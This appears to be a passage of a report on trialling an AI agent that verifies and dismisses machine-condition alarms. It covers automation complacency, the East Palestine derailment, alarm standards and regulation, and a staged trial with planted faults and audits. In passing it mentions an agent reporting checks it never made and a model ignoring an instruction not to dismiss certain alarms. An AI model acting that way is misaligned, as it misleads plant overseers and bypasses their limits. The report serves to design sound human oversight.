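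Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on such conditions in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that people monitor an automated system less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. The effect appears in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They also report that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent people from following an aid's wrong advice. Reminding analysts to be more careful after a missed fault will therefore probably do little to prevent another.

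This seems to conflict with the finding that people give good aids too little weight. The effort of checking may explain much of the difference. In a simple detection task, people immediately form their own impression of the signal and tend to trust it. When forming an independent opinion takes work, accepting the aid's answer becomes more attractive. *Trusting the Tool* cites a systematic review of medical decision aids in which the effort of checking was one factor in how often wrong advice led to errors. Reading a bearing's spectra and trends is hard work, so analysts are probably more at risk of agreeing too readily than of giving the aid too little weight.

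Newer evidence from AI tools supports this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort, and when they viewed AI favourably. Many approval screens make it harder to disagree than to agree. For example, an analyst may be able to confirm a dismissal with one click but have to open the data and write an annotation to reject it.

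Asking the agent to explain itself may not help. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely too much on an AI, and they reduce overreliance only when checking the answer is easier than solving the task alone. An analyst can easily check a marked peak at the outer-race frequency, but has to open every channel to check a claim of "no sign of damage on any channel".

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces this over-reliance. But the analyst then takes as long on each alarm as before, so the plant loses most of the time it hoped to save. The approach could still be practical for serious alarms or a small sample.

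Agents may also trust their own tools too much. *Trusting the Tool* tests whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too heavily on an analysis program's assurances. *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools: Unrealized Complementarity in Industrial Fault Diagnosis* (2026) examines models placed above conventional fault-diagnosis tools in factories. If an agent defers to a tool that finds no fault and the analyst defers to the agent, all three agree, but only the tool has examined the data.

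### Whether two analysts would agree

Analysts can reliably correct an agent only if their own verdicts are reliable. One way to test this is to give the same alarms to several analysts who can't see each other's answers. The NREL gearbox test comes fairly close, because 16 teams received identical recordings. Their scores differed, so the teams can't all have agreed, but the scores don't show how often any two teams gave the same verdict. The MindRAG study doesn't show how often analysts agree either, because it only reports an analyst disagreeing with a language model.

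Measuring agreement on alarms requires some care. Suppose two analysts each examine 100 alarms and each judge 20 to be real, but only 15 of these are the same alarms. They agree on 90 of the 100, which sounds good. But if they had each picked 20 alarms at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, mostly false ones. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance:

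*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Each analyst would dismiss a quarter of the alarms that the other considers real, which is a more useful figure for a plant than kappa.

This limits what a plant can learn by scoring an agent against one analyst's verdicts. If the plant scored the second analyst the same way, that analyst's retention would be 75%. An agent with the same score could be as good as a human expert, or it could be worse and have happened to agree with the first analyst on the easy cases. No agent could demonstrate 99.7% retention against the first analyst's verdicts unless it copied that analyst's mistakes. To support a claim that strong, the plant needs to check the agent's verdicts against what was found when machines were opened.

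### The derailment at East Palestine

On the evening of 3 February 2023, a Norfolk Southern freight train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, after a wheel bearing overheated and failed. Thirty-eight cars left the track, 11 of them tank cars carrying hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. The evacuation affected about 2,100 residents for five days, but nobody died.

Railways monitor wheel bearings with detectors beside the track, which measure each bearing's temperature as the train passes. Norfolk Southern's system sent a critical alarm directly to the crew by radio if a bearing was more than 200°F (111°C) hotter than the surrounding air. Less urgent alerts went only to a desk where an analyst decided what to do. One analyst at a time covered the whole railway, working from home in 12-hour shifts. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates safety on US railways, reported the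 readings from the failing bearing in July 2024:

| Time | Detector | Temperature above the surrounding air | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7:47 pm | Sebring | 38°F (21°C) | No alert |
| 8:13 pm | Salem | 103°F (57°C) | The system sent a low-priority alert to the analyst |
| 8:52 pm | East Palestine | 253°F (141°C) | The system sent a critical alarm to the crew, and the train derailed about a minute later |

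The analyst didn't notice the Salem alert because three other trains had critical alarms at the same time. The software gave no further warning, since the railway had no procedure for passing an unanswered alert to someone else. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Rail company botched decision to blow open vinyl chloride cars in Ohio* (2024), the analyst had no formal breaks and often rushed to get lunch and return to the screen.

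It is far from certain that a second analyst would have prevented the accident. The Salem alert was for a sudden rise in a bearing's temperature at a single detector, and the rules did not require anyone to stop the train for that. Only a trend over several detectors triggered an inspection. Accounts differ on what the analyst should have done. The Los Angeles Times reports that a single high reading would have led to no action. The Federal Railroad Administration found that the analyst was supposed to monitor the bearing, talk to the crew and email the operations centre, but that the procedure set no time limit for these steps and did not specify what the operations centre should do with the email.

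Waiting for a second reading is a sensible way to avoid stopping trains because of one bad measurement. But the next detector was 19 miles away, and by the time the train reached it 39 minutes later, it was too late. MindRAG's ten-batch rule for suspected cable and sensor faults similarly meant waiting ten days in the replay, which used daily batches. That is reasonable for a paper mill bearing that takes a year to fail, but it would have used up almost all the warning time for the cracked helicopter pinion.

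The bearing had given little earlier sign of trouble. At the nine detectors before Salem, over five hours, it was between 21 and 44°F above the surrounding air, with no upward trend. Healthy bearings typically run 20 to 25°F above air temperature. A lower alarm threshold might have flagged some of those readings, but it would presumably have flagged many healthy bearings too. As with the metal particle from helicopter G-REDL, there was effectively only one chance to act in time.

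### Why the detectors read too low

A security camera near the Salem detector filmed flames and sparks coming from the bearing as the train passed. The detector reported 103°F above the surrounding air, well below the 170°F that would have set off even a "warm" alarm. Inspectors, the railway and the manufacturer later tested the detectors at Sebring, Salem and East Palestine and found that they worked as intended.

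The detectors' infrared sensors measure heat at a bearing's surface, but the damage and friction are inside. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, explains in *Failed Wheel Bearing Caused Norfolk Southern Train Derailment in East Palestine, Ohio* (2024) that the internal temperature is difficult to measure accurately. The Board concluded that this difficulty, the railway's procedures and the distance between detectors together left the crew without adequate warning.

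A plant can easily overlook this kind of error because a calibration test shows only that the sensor measures surface temperature correctly, not that surface temperature is a good guide to the bearing's condition. If the analyst had opened the alert, they would have seen a moderately warm bearing that needed watching.

The NTSB made recommendations to the railway, its industry association and the regulator, among others. They cover trackside monitoring's failure to diagnose a hot bearing in time, as well as the tank cars, the training of volunteer firefighters, hazard signs that burned away and the poor information given to local officials. The Federal Railroad Administration addressed the desk more directly, finding that the desk's procedures and staffing may both have contributed to the accident. Norfolk Southern later put two people on duty there and was trying to add a third.

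### Five ways to lose a true alarm

At East Palestine, a low priority, an overloaded analyst, a lenient rule and a misleading sensor all worked against the same alert. The experiments add a reviewer who looks at the alarm but agrees too readily. An AI verifier could reduce some of these problems, but it could also make each of them worse:

| What goes wrong | How an AI verifier could help | How it could do harm |
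|---|---|---|
| The alarm gets too low a priority | It compares the reading with the machine's history and raises the priority | It gives a serious alarm a low priority, and nobody gets to it |
| The analyst has too much to do | It examines every alarm within seconds and removes false ones | The plant employs fewer analysts and has nobody to spare on a bad day |
| The analyst agrees too readily | It presents evidence against its own verdict | Its record of correct verdicts and fluent reasons discourage checking |
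| The rules require no action | It points out when the evidence seems more serious than the rule assumes | It applies a bad rule consistently to every machine |
| The sensor is misleading | It compares the reading with other sensors | It writes a convincing explanation of the wrong number |

The case for an agent is strongest when analysts are overloaded. An agent works without breaks, and it could have examined the Salem alert while the analyst dealt with the other three trains. But plants should estimate this benefit carefully, because an agent mostly saves time on false alarms, and the dangerous hours are those with several real ones. If three machines fail at once, a good agent passes on all three alarms, and the analyst is as busy as before. A plant that had cut its staff because the average day was quieter would be less prepared for this than it is now. Plants should measure how long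 urgent alarms wait during the busiest hours, as well as how many alarms each analyst handles in a year.

Part of the remedy doesn't require AI. A timer that passes an unanswered alert to a second person after five minutes would have left more than half an hour before the derailment. Such a timer can't judge whether an alert is valid, so it also can't dismiss one through faulty reasoning.

When an analyst is busy, a low rank from an agent that only ranks alarms can work as a dismissal, just as a "normal" rating from IBM's agent can. Ranking seems safer than dismissing because every alarm stays on the list, but the Salem alert stayed on the list too. A plant should therefore test an agent's rankings as carefully as its dismissals. A useful test is to count how many real alarms analysts would reach in time if they could review only the top third of the list.

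It is hard to say whether an agent would have helped with the rule. An agent with permission to contact the crew could have alerted them to the 65°F rise between two detectors. An agent that learned from the railway's past decisions might equally have inferred that people usually ignore single warm readings, and dismissed this one. The outcome would have depended on the railway's instructions to the agent, and someone at the railway would first have had to recognise that the rule was dangerous.

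The firmest limit on analyst confirmation is what the sensors measure. Neither the analyst nor the agent could see the flames, because the camera belonged to someone else and the railway had no access to its footage. A different kind of measurement would have been more valuable than a second person reading the same one. Some US railways have acoustic detectors on their tracks that pick up the sound of flawed bearings, but only in a few places. In a paper mill, the equivalent would be to check a quiet vibration signal against the temperature, the oil or the sensor on the other side of the roller before dismissing an alarm on an important machine.

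Analysts' tendency to agree too readily is the problem an AI verifier is most likely to make worse. The problem grows as the agent improves, because analysts get less practice in finding mistakes when the agent makes fewer of them.

### What a weak check is worth

None of this means that a plant should drop the analyst. Suppose the example plant, where a review costs 50 euros and a missed fault 50,000, has an analyst confirm all 650 dismissals from 1,000 alarms. The reviews cost 32,500 euros, less than the plant would lose from a single missed fault. Ten of the dismissals are wrong, so the analyst only has to catch one of them for the reviews to pay for themselves:

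| Share of wrong dismissals the analyst catches | Faults still lost | Net saving from the reviews | Agent's retention as it appears to the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | €417,500 | 95.5% |
| 50% | 5 | €217,500 | 97.4% |
| 10% | 9 | €17,500 | 99.5% |

The estimated savings are slightly too high because analysts also see faults that aren't there. If they wrongly reject 2% of the 640 correct dismissals and each rejection leads to a needless job costing 1,000 euros, the plant loses another 12,800 euros. An analyst who catches half of the agent's errors is still well worth paying, but one who catches only a tenth barely covers the cost.

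Analysts also contribute knowledge that error rates don't measure. For example, they can phone the machine hall and ask whether someone has just moved a cable. This is a good reason to keep a person involved, but only if that person has time to call.

The best argument against weak review is in the last column of the table, which shows the retention the plant would calculate if it treated the analyst's confirmations as the truth. The agent's real retention is 95% in every row, but when the analyst overlooks a wrong dismissal, the plant records it as correct. The calculated retention therefore rises as the analyst checks less carefully, and it would reach 100% if the analyst approved everything.

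This could lead a plant to remove the analyst for the wrong reason. The plant needed an agent with 99.7% retention before unreviewed dismissals would be worthwhile. After a year of careless confirmations, the records could show 99.5%, and a manager might reasonably think the agent was nearly ready. The records would also show that the analyst almost never disagreed, making the review seem like a waste of time. An excellent agent with a careful analyst would produce much the same records.

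Weak review can also lead the plant to take risks it would otherwise avoid. Managers may postpone a second sensor, or let the agent handle more important machines, because they believe that a person checks each verdict. Norfolk Southern had a person at the desk day and night to review alerts, but the value of that review depended on how many alerts the analyst could examine properly in an hour and what they had the authority to do about them.

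The plant therefore needs to measure the confirmation step's own catch rate, which is the share of the agent's wrong dismissals that the analyst notices under a normal workload. It can't calculate this rate from ordinary records, such as counts of analyst approvals, because they don't show the errors that nobody noticed. Instead, it has to mix cases with known answers into the analyst's workload, or have a second analyst judge some of the dismissals without seeing the agent's verdict.

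## Official requirements and the design of a staged plant trial

Official texts cover how to record, authorise and limit an agent's decisions to dismiss alarms. None of the main ones sets a maximum rate of wrong dismissals, so the plant has to choose that limit itself and design a trial that can test whether the agent stays within it.

### Alarm standards

The main standards for industrial alarms are ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, and its international counterpart, IEC 62682. According to Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021), insurers and regulators accept ISA-18.2 as good engineering practice.

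Neither standard clearly covers an analyst's alarms. ISA's *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022) repeats the standard's definition of an alarm as "requiring a timely response" from the operator. The early damage on the Swedish drying cylinder required only watching, so an alarm about it may not meet that definition. The international standard, IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), covers alarms that reach an operator through the control system, so it may not cover a separate queue that only an analyst reads. Their rules on suppressing alarms are still the best available model for dismissals.

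ISA-18.2 describes three kinds of suppression. An operator can "shelve" an alarm for a limited time. Engineers can program the system to hide alarms in certain conditions, such as a low-flow alarm when the pump is off. Maintenance staff can take an alarm out of service during a repair. An agent's dismissal resembles both shelving and programmed suppression, since the agent judges each case as an operator would but does so automatically. A plant could reasonably apply the rules for both, so that engineers authorise in advance which classes of alarm the agent may dismiss, and each dismissal expires after a set time.

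The system has to show a list of shelved alarms, which reappear when their time runs out. ISA-18.2 also calls for "management of change", meaning that someone reviews and authorises every change to the alarm system before it is made. Siemens recommends recording who made each change and when, with the old and new values. The IEC standard sets requirements for a management of change procedure but leaves its design to the plant.

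ISA-18.2's numerical targets concern workload. An average of six alarms an hour per operator is very likely to be acceptable, and 12 is the most an operator can manage. The Swedish analysts received a little over twenty alarms per working day, or fewer than three an hour, which is well within the target, although each alarm takes them far longer than it takes an operator. An agent that dismissed every alarm would also meet the target, so meeting it doesn't show that the agent's dismissals are correct.

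The word "audit" can also mislead, because a plant could probably pass an audit in ISA's sense without anybody checking whether the dismissed alarms were false. Such an audit compares the alarm system with its targets and examines working practices, such as how staff control changes.

### Standards for diagnosis and analysts

Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are closer to the analyst's work. ISO 17359 describes a condition monitoring programme, from choosing machines and measurements to deciding on maintenance. It includes a step for increasing confidence in a diagnosis before anyone acts on it, and recommends inspecting parts after a repair to confirm the diagnosis. ISO 13379-1 explains how to link each way a machine can fail to its symptoms, and how to rate how confidently each failure can be detected and diagnosed. A plant could use those ratings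 to help choose which alarms to delegate first.

ISO 18436-2 covers the certification of vibration analysts in four categories, based on training, experience and an examination. Software has no equivalent certificate. A current language model might well pass the written examination, but Damarla and Zhu's reworded questions showed that multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of skill. The certificate also doesn't measure what share of real faults a human analyst misses, so a plant can't use it to set a pass mark for an agent.

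### Government guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies from seven countries jointly published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, voluntary guidance on using AI with the computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its firmest statement is that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

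Safety here means preventing physical harm to people or property. A loose cable on a minor roller is hardly a safety matter, but a fan wheel working loose from its mount could be. Before a trial, a plant should therefore list the alarms that could involve injury and bar the agent from dismissing them without analyst review at any stage.

CISA and its partners also give advice that fits alarm verification well. They recommend that operators test AI away from production equipment before trying it in service, and decide in advance when poor performance would make them return to a system without AI. Operators should know how many false positives and false negatives to expect, and compare the number of false positives with the number of true positives. The agencies recommend training staff to check an AI's output by other means, including their own senses.

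The guidance includes a fictional assessment of AI for predicting failures in an industrial generator. The project's targets are to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. False alarms should be "rare" and failure detection "reliable", but the assessment gives no figure for either. It lists only one risk, replacing equipment too early, and doesn't discuss the consequences of a missed failure. A system could meet both targets in a good year and still miss a fault that destroys the generator.

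### When the EU AI Act applies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too readily, override them and stop them. Article 26 requires the user of such a system, here the plant, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it.

For industrial systems, neither article requires a person to confirm each output before it takes effect. Even a high-risk agent could therefore dismiss alarms without review, provided people could follow what it was doing and intervene. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not set a numerical threshold.

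These duties don't apply yet. They were postponed by an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in service by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A plant that later replaces its agent's language model would have to check whether the replacement is a significant design change.

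Most maintenance agents will probably not be high-risk. The relevant high-risk uses are safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. That list covers water companies but not paper mills. The introduction to the amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that a system has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems that serve only efficiency, automation or performance don't have a safety function.

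However, SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* describes a separate route to high-risk status for systems whose malfunction would endanger health, safety or property, whatever their purpose. A wrongly dismissed alarm could let a machine destroy itself, which would be damage to property. But according to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the European Commission's draft guidelines give predictive maintenance of gas pipelines as an example that is not high-risk, as long as the existing safety systems keep working independently.

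By the same reasoning, an agent that can't affect a machine's protection system is probably outside the high-risk category, so the plant has both a legal and a technical reason to keep the agent separate from that system. But the plant can't rely on this completely, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. For AI built into new machinery, the requirements will come mainly through the separate Machinery Regulation.

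### Controlled introduction on helicopters

Aviation regulators come closest to asking for a staged trial. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on helicopter health monitoring, in Advisory Circular 29-2C, uses the word "credit" for permission for a monitoring system to add to, replace or intervene in accepted maintenance. An applicant has to explain the physics of the fault and validate the method, for example with service experience or deliberately damaged parts, before a controlled introduction to service.

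The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on certification rule CS 29.1465 includes a similar phase, called a "controlled service introduction", in which the manufacturer and operators check what they couldn't verify before the system entered service. The rule requires a reliable means of detecting the monitored failures early, but doesn't quantify "reliable". The UK CAA's *Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring* (2018) gives operators further guidance on system design and use.

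So even here the people involved have to agree on what is good enough. A helicopter manufacturer has to convince a regulator, but in a factory the manager who wants the savings may also approve the trial. A plant could partly correct for this by giving the final decision to someone who is responsible for breakdowns and whose budget doesn't gain from fewer analyst hours.

### A trial in four stages

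No official text prescribes the trial described here. It combines the rules above with the evidence on replays, live trials and human review, and its numbers are illustrative. Before the trial begins, the agent should have completed the robustness tests described earlier and a replay of past alarms that excludes notes written after each alarm. It should also have forwarded the alarms from the plant's worst past failures.

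| Stage | What the plant records | Who judges | Condition for moving on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Shadow running** | The agent's verdict and tool calls, the analyst's own verdict, and what the crew finds | The analyst, who can't see the agent's verdict; a second analyst checks disagreements and a sample of agreements | The agent retains at least as many real alarms as a second analyst would, and loses none from serious faults | Its verdicts change from run to run, or it reports checks that it didn't make |
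| **2. Agent proposes, analyst confirms** | As in stage 1, plus review times, changed verdicts and planted faults caught | The analyst; a second analyst judges a random sample without seeing either verdict | In one narrow class, enough separate faults without a wrong dismissal | The analyst catches fewer planted faults than when working alone, or urgent alarms wait longer |
| **3. Unreviewed dismissal in one narrow class** | Each dismissal and its expiry date, audit results and repair findings | An analyst judges the audit sample; the crew reports what it finds | A full follow-up period with losses below the limit set beforehand | One confirmed wrong dismissal, or a change of model, prompt or sensor |
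| **4. Wider classes** | As in stage 3, separately for each class | As in stage 3 | New evidence for each class, starting from shadow running | As in stage 3; every class with the same cause of error goes back |

Shadow running adds little work because the analyst would have examined the alarms anyway. The extra work falls on the second analyst, who has to review some of the cases where the agent and the first analyst agreed. If the plant checked only disagreements, it would miss any fault that both had overlooked. A year is a sensible minimum for this stage, since the Swedish bearing took that long to go from the first sign to replacement.

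The condition for leaving stage 1 is deliberately modest. An agent that performs like a second analyst is useful to someone who still examines each alarm, but it is nowhere near good enough to dismiss expensive faults alone. In stage 2, the analyst may start to agree with the agent too readily, so a plant should measure how many planted faults the analyst catches during stage 1 and use that as the baseline for stage 2.

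The plant should be able to return to an earlier stage of the trial more easily than it can advance to the next. It loses a few weeks of saved work if it suspends the dismissal of alarms without review by mistake, but it may lose a machine if it suspends too late. The conditions for suspension have to be written down before the trial starts, since a manager whose project has nearly succeeded will find reasons to excuse one bad dismissal.

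Work orders can go through the same stages, but the evidence comes faster because the crew checks each one. A plant might let the agent order cable repairs long before it lets the agent dismiss any alarms.

### Repeat alarms from a known cable fault

Repeat alarms from a cable fault that an analyst has already confirmed are probably the best ones to let the agent dismiss first without review. The agent could dismiss a new alarm from that sensor only while a work order for the cable is open, and for no more than 14 days at a time. If the signal starts to differ from the confirmed cable fault, the agent has to pass the alarm to an analyst.

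These limits do more than prevent accidents. They also reduce the amount of evidence the plant needs, because they make each mistake cheaper. In the earlier example, a missed fault cost as much as 1,000 reviews, and the plant needed 2,995 correct dismissals in a row to justify acting without review. Suppose the plant includes only machines whose bearings fail slowly and that have a second sensor nearby, so that a wrong dismissal costs 2,500 euros on average, or 50 reviews. The tolerable error rate is then 1 in 50, or 2%, and the number of cases falls to 149:

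0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3

Repeat alarms from one cable are not independent, so these have to be 149 separate cable faults. If the plant has 60 cable faults a year, with five repeat alarms each, it will take two and a half years of shadow running and confirmed proposals to reach that number. Three similar mills using the same agent could reach it in ten months. The 2,500 euros is also an assumption that needs checking. A 14-day dismissal would be far too long on a machine where damage can become a failure in 11 days, as on the helicopter with the cracked pinion.

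Another advantage of this class is that nobody has to open the machine to check the bearing. Once the crew has replaced the cable, the next clean recording shows whether the bearing was damaged all along.

The financial gain is small, though. Three hundred dismissals a year save 15,000 euros in reviews, or 12,000 if an analyst still audits a fifth of them. The plant may not need an agent for this at all. Siemens notes that up to 80% of alarms can come from 10 to 20 measuring points, and repairing those points is better than dismissing their alarms. A fixed rule that shelves alarms from any sensor with an open cable order would be simpler than an agent, and GE's method for suppressing repeat alarms on helicopters worked without a language model. The trial should run such a rule alongside the agent. The agent is worth using only if it detects more often than the rule does that alarms first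 caused by a faulty cable are now caused by a bearing fault.

### Blind reading and planted faults

An analyst who has seen the agent's verdict can no longer give an independent one. During shadow running, the software hides the agent's verdict. In stage 2, it could hide the verdict for a random tenth of alarms until the analyst has entered their own. This reduces the time saved, but it keeps the analyst in practice and lets the plant continue comparing the analyst's verdicts with the agent's.

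A trial stage that covers a tenth of the year's alarms won't reveal much about rare errors. At the example plant, that is 200 alarms, of which 40 are real, and an agent that retains 95% of real alarms would wrongly dismiss two. Two cases are too few to estimate how often the analyst catches the agent's mistakes.

The trial therefore needs planted faults, which are recordings of confirmed past faults that the software inserts into the queue as if they were new. Airport security systems similarly add images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage. To test the confirmation step, the software must also attach a wrong dismissal to each planted case, with the kind of explanation the agent normally gives. The plant can take these dismissals from the agent's actual mistakes in replays. The software should reveal the test as soon as the analyst answers, before anyone sends out a crew, and it must never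 hide the machine's real data.

Planting two cases a week gives about 100 a year. If the analyst catches 80 of them, the exact 95% interval for the catch rate is 71% to 87%. The rate in ordinary work is probably lower. The agent makes about 20 wrong dismissals a year by itself, so planting 100 more makes them six times as common, and people look more carefully when they expect to find errors. Planting fewer cases reduces this effect, but estimating the catch rate then takes longer.

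The same recordings can test the agent in stage 3. They have to arrive through the normal route, under the name of a machine that the agent hasn't linked to that fault.

### Finding out whether a dismissal was right

Once dismissals take effect without review, the audit sample is the main source of evidence about the agent's errors. A separate program should draw the sample at random after the agent gives its verdict, so that the agent cannot tell from the alarm which cases someone will check. Auditing one repeat from each of the 60 cable faults gives 60 roughly independent cases a year.

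A plant could suspend the class at the first confirmed error in this audit:

| Agent's true error rate | Chance that the audit suspends it within a year |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 26% |
| 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 95% |

A good agent would be suspended by chance about once every four years, which is tolerable. But an agent exactly at the 2% limit would have a 30% chance of going a year without suspension, so the audit can't be the only safeguard.

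Removed parts provide better evidence. The crew should photograph every bearing it replaces, grade the damage and record which alarms the agent had passed on or dismissed. This includes bearings from routine overhauls, which take place whether or not anyone suspects a fault. An audit of signals could miss a damaged bearing in a machine whose alarms the agent had dismissed. If an outside workshop does the inspection, the plant should require a report in the contract, so that it doesn't end up without one as Bristow did.

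The remaining evidence takes time to collect, so the plant shouldn't widen the agent's role based on recent dismissals until the follow-up period for that kind of fault has passed. For the cable class, follow-up can end some weeks after the repair, once several clean recordings have arrived.

### Permissions and changes

The agent's permissions should prevent most of the harmful actions it could take. CISA and its partners recommend sending data out of the plant network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing connection into the network. An alarm verifier could work from this exported data. It would need permission only to pass an alarm on, ask for more data or, for alarms in its assigned class, dismiss the alarm until a given date. It shouldn't be able to change thresholds, edit analysts' annotations or renew its own dismissals indefinitely. Its dismissals should also stay out of the past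 cases it consults.

Misra and colleagues distinguish advisory, supervised and constrained autonomous authority, which correspond roughly to the stages of the trial. Their framework allows an agent's authority to be reduced when the data are poor or the plant is behaving abnormally, but not increased on the basis of the model's own justification. A plant could apply this by requiring analysts to review every dismissal during a start-up, after a major repair or whenever several sensors fail at once.

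The software has to enforce these limits outside the language model. An instruction not to dismiss bearing alarms is only part of the model's input, and the model may not follow it. A fixed program can reject any dismissal without an open cable order, whatever the model outputs. CISA and its partners also recommend giving the AI its own identity in the logs so that investigators can tell its actions from those of staff.

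A new model, a reworded prompt, a different type of sensor or a database update can each alter the agent's verdicts, so the plant should treat all of them as changes to the alarm system under ISA-18.2. Before a change takes effect, the plant would run the stored alarms, the known failures and the planted cases through both the old and new versions and examine every verdict that differs. The agent would then return to shadow running for the affected class.

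How long it stays there depends on the change. If a reworded prompt changes no verdicts, a few weeks may be enough. A new language model could fail in ways the stored alarms don't cover, so the 149 cable faults collected with the old model would be weak evidence about the new one. The plant needs a contract that lets it keep a fixed version, because a supplier who replaces the model without notice invalidates the plant's evidence. Conditions can also change without an update. ISA warns that a good alarm system may deteriorate as sensors and processes change, so the audit has to continue for as long as the agent dismisses alarms.

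### What the Swedish mammography trial tested

Medical researchers have already run a large trial of a similar kind. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on about 106,000 Swedish women randomly assigned to one of two ways of reading breast X-rays. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, software gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the lower-risk images and two read those with the highest risk, with the software marking suspicious areas.

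The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. They are comparable to missed faults, since some were probably visible at the screening and others grew afterwards. The researchers had to follow the women for about two years to count them.

| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 | 262 |
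| **Interval cancers** | 82 | 93 |
| **Sensitivity** | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Sensitivity here is the share of all these cancers that radiologists found at screening. It clearly rose with AI, and false alarms did not increase. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this result was much less certain, with a 95% interval from 35% fewer to 18% more.

Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so many of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may still have helped those women, or some may have had treatment they didn't need. Similarly, an agent that passed on more alarms about slight bearing damage could raise its measured retention without preventing any breakdowns. A plant should therefore count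 breakdowns and late repairs as well as retention.

The researchers also decided beforehand how much worse the AI-supported method could be and still be acceptable, which none of the industrial texts requires. They set the limit at 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval, 18%, was just inside it. Showing even that much required a trial of this size. If a mill had ten missed faults a year, about 18 mills would have to take part for a year to produce as many missed faults as the trial had interval cancers. They would have to assign whole machines at random, because repeat alarms from one machine are related.

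The trial provides no evidence for unreviewed dismissal, because at least one radiologist read every woman's images. It supports something closer to stage 2, in which the software sets how much human attention each case receives. Interim results showed that this arrangement cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the trial.

A plant could copy this arrangement. Suppose a full review takes 20 minutes, and the analyst spends three minutes instead on each of the 1,300 alarms a year that the agent would dismiss. The analyst's time on the plant's 2,000 alarms would fall from 667 hours to 298, a saving of 55%. Removing the short review would save another 65 hours, raising the total saving to 65%. At 50 euros per full review, those 65 hours are worth about 9,750 euros. If a missed fault costs 50,000 euros, the short review pays for itself by catching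 one of the agent's 20 wrong dismissals every five years.
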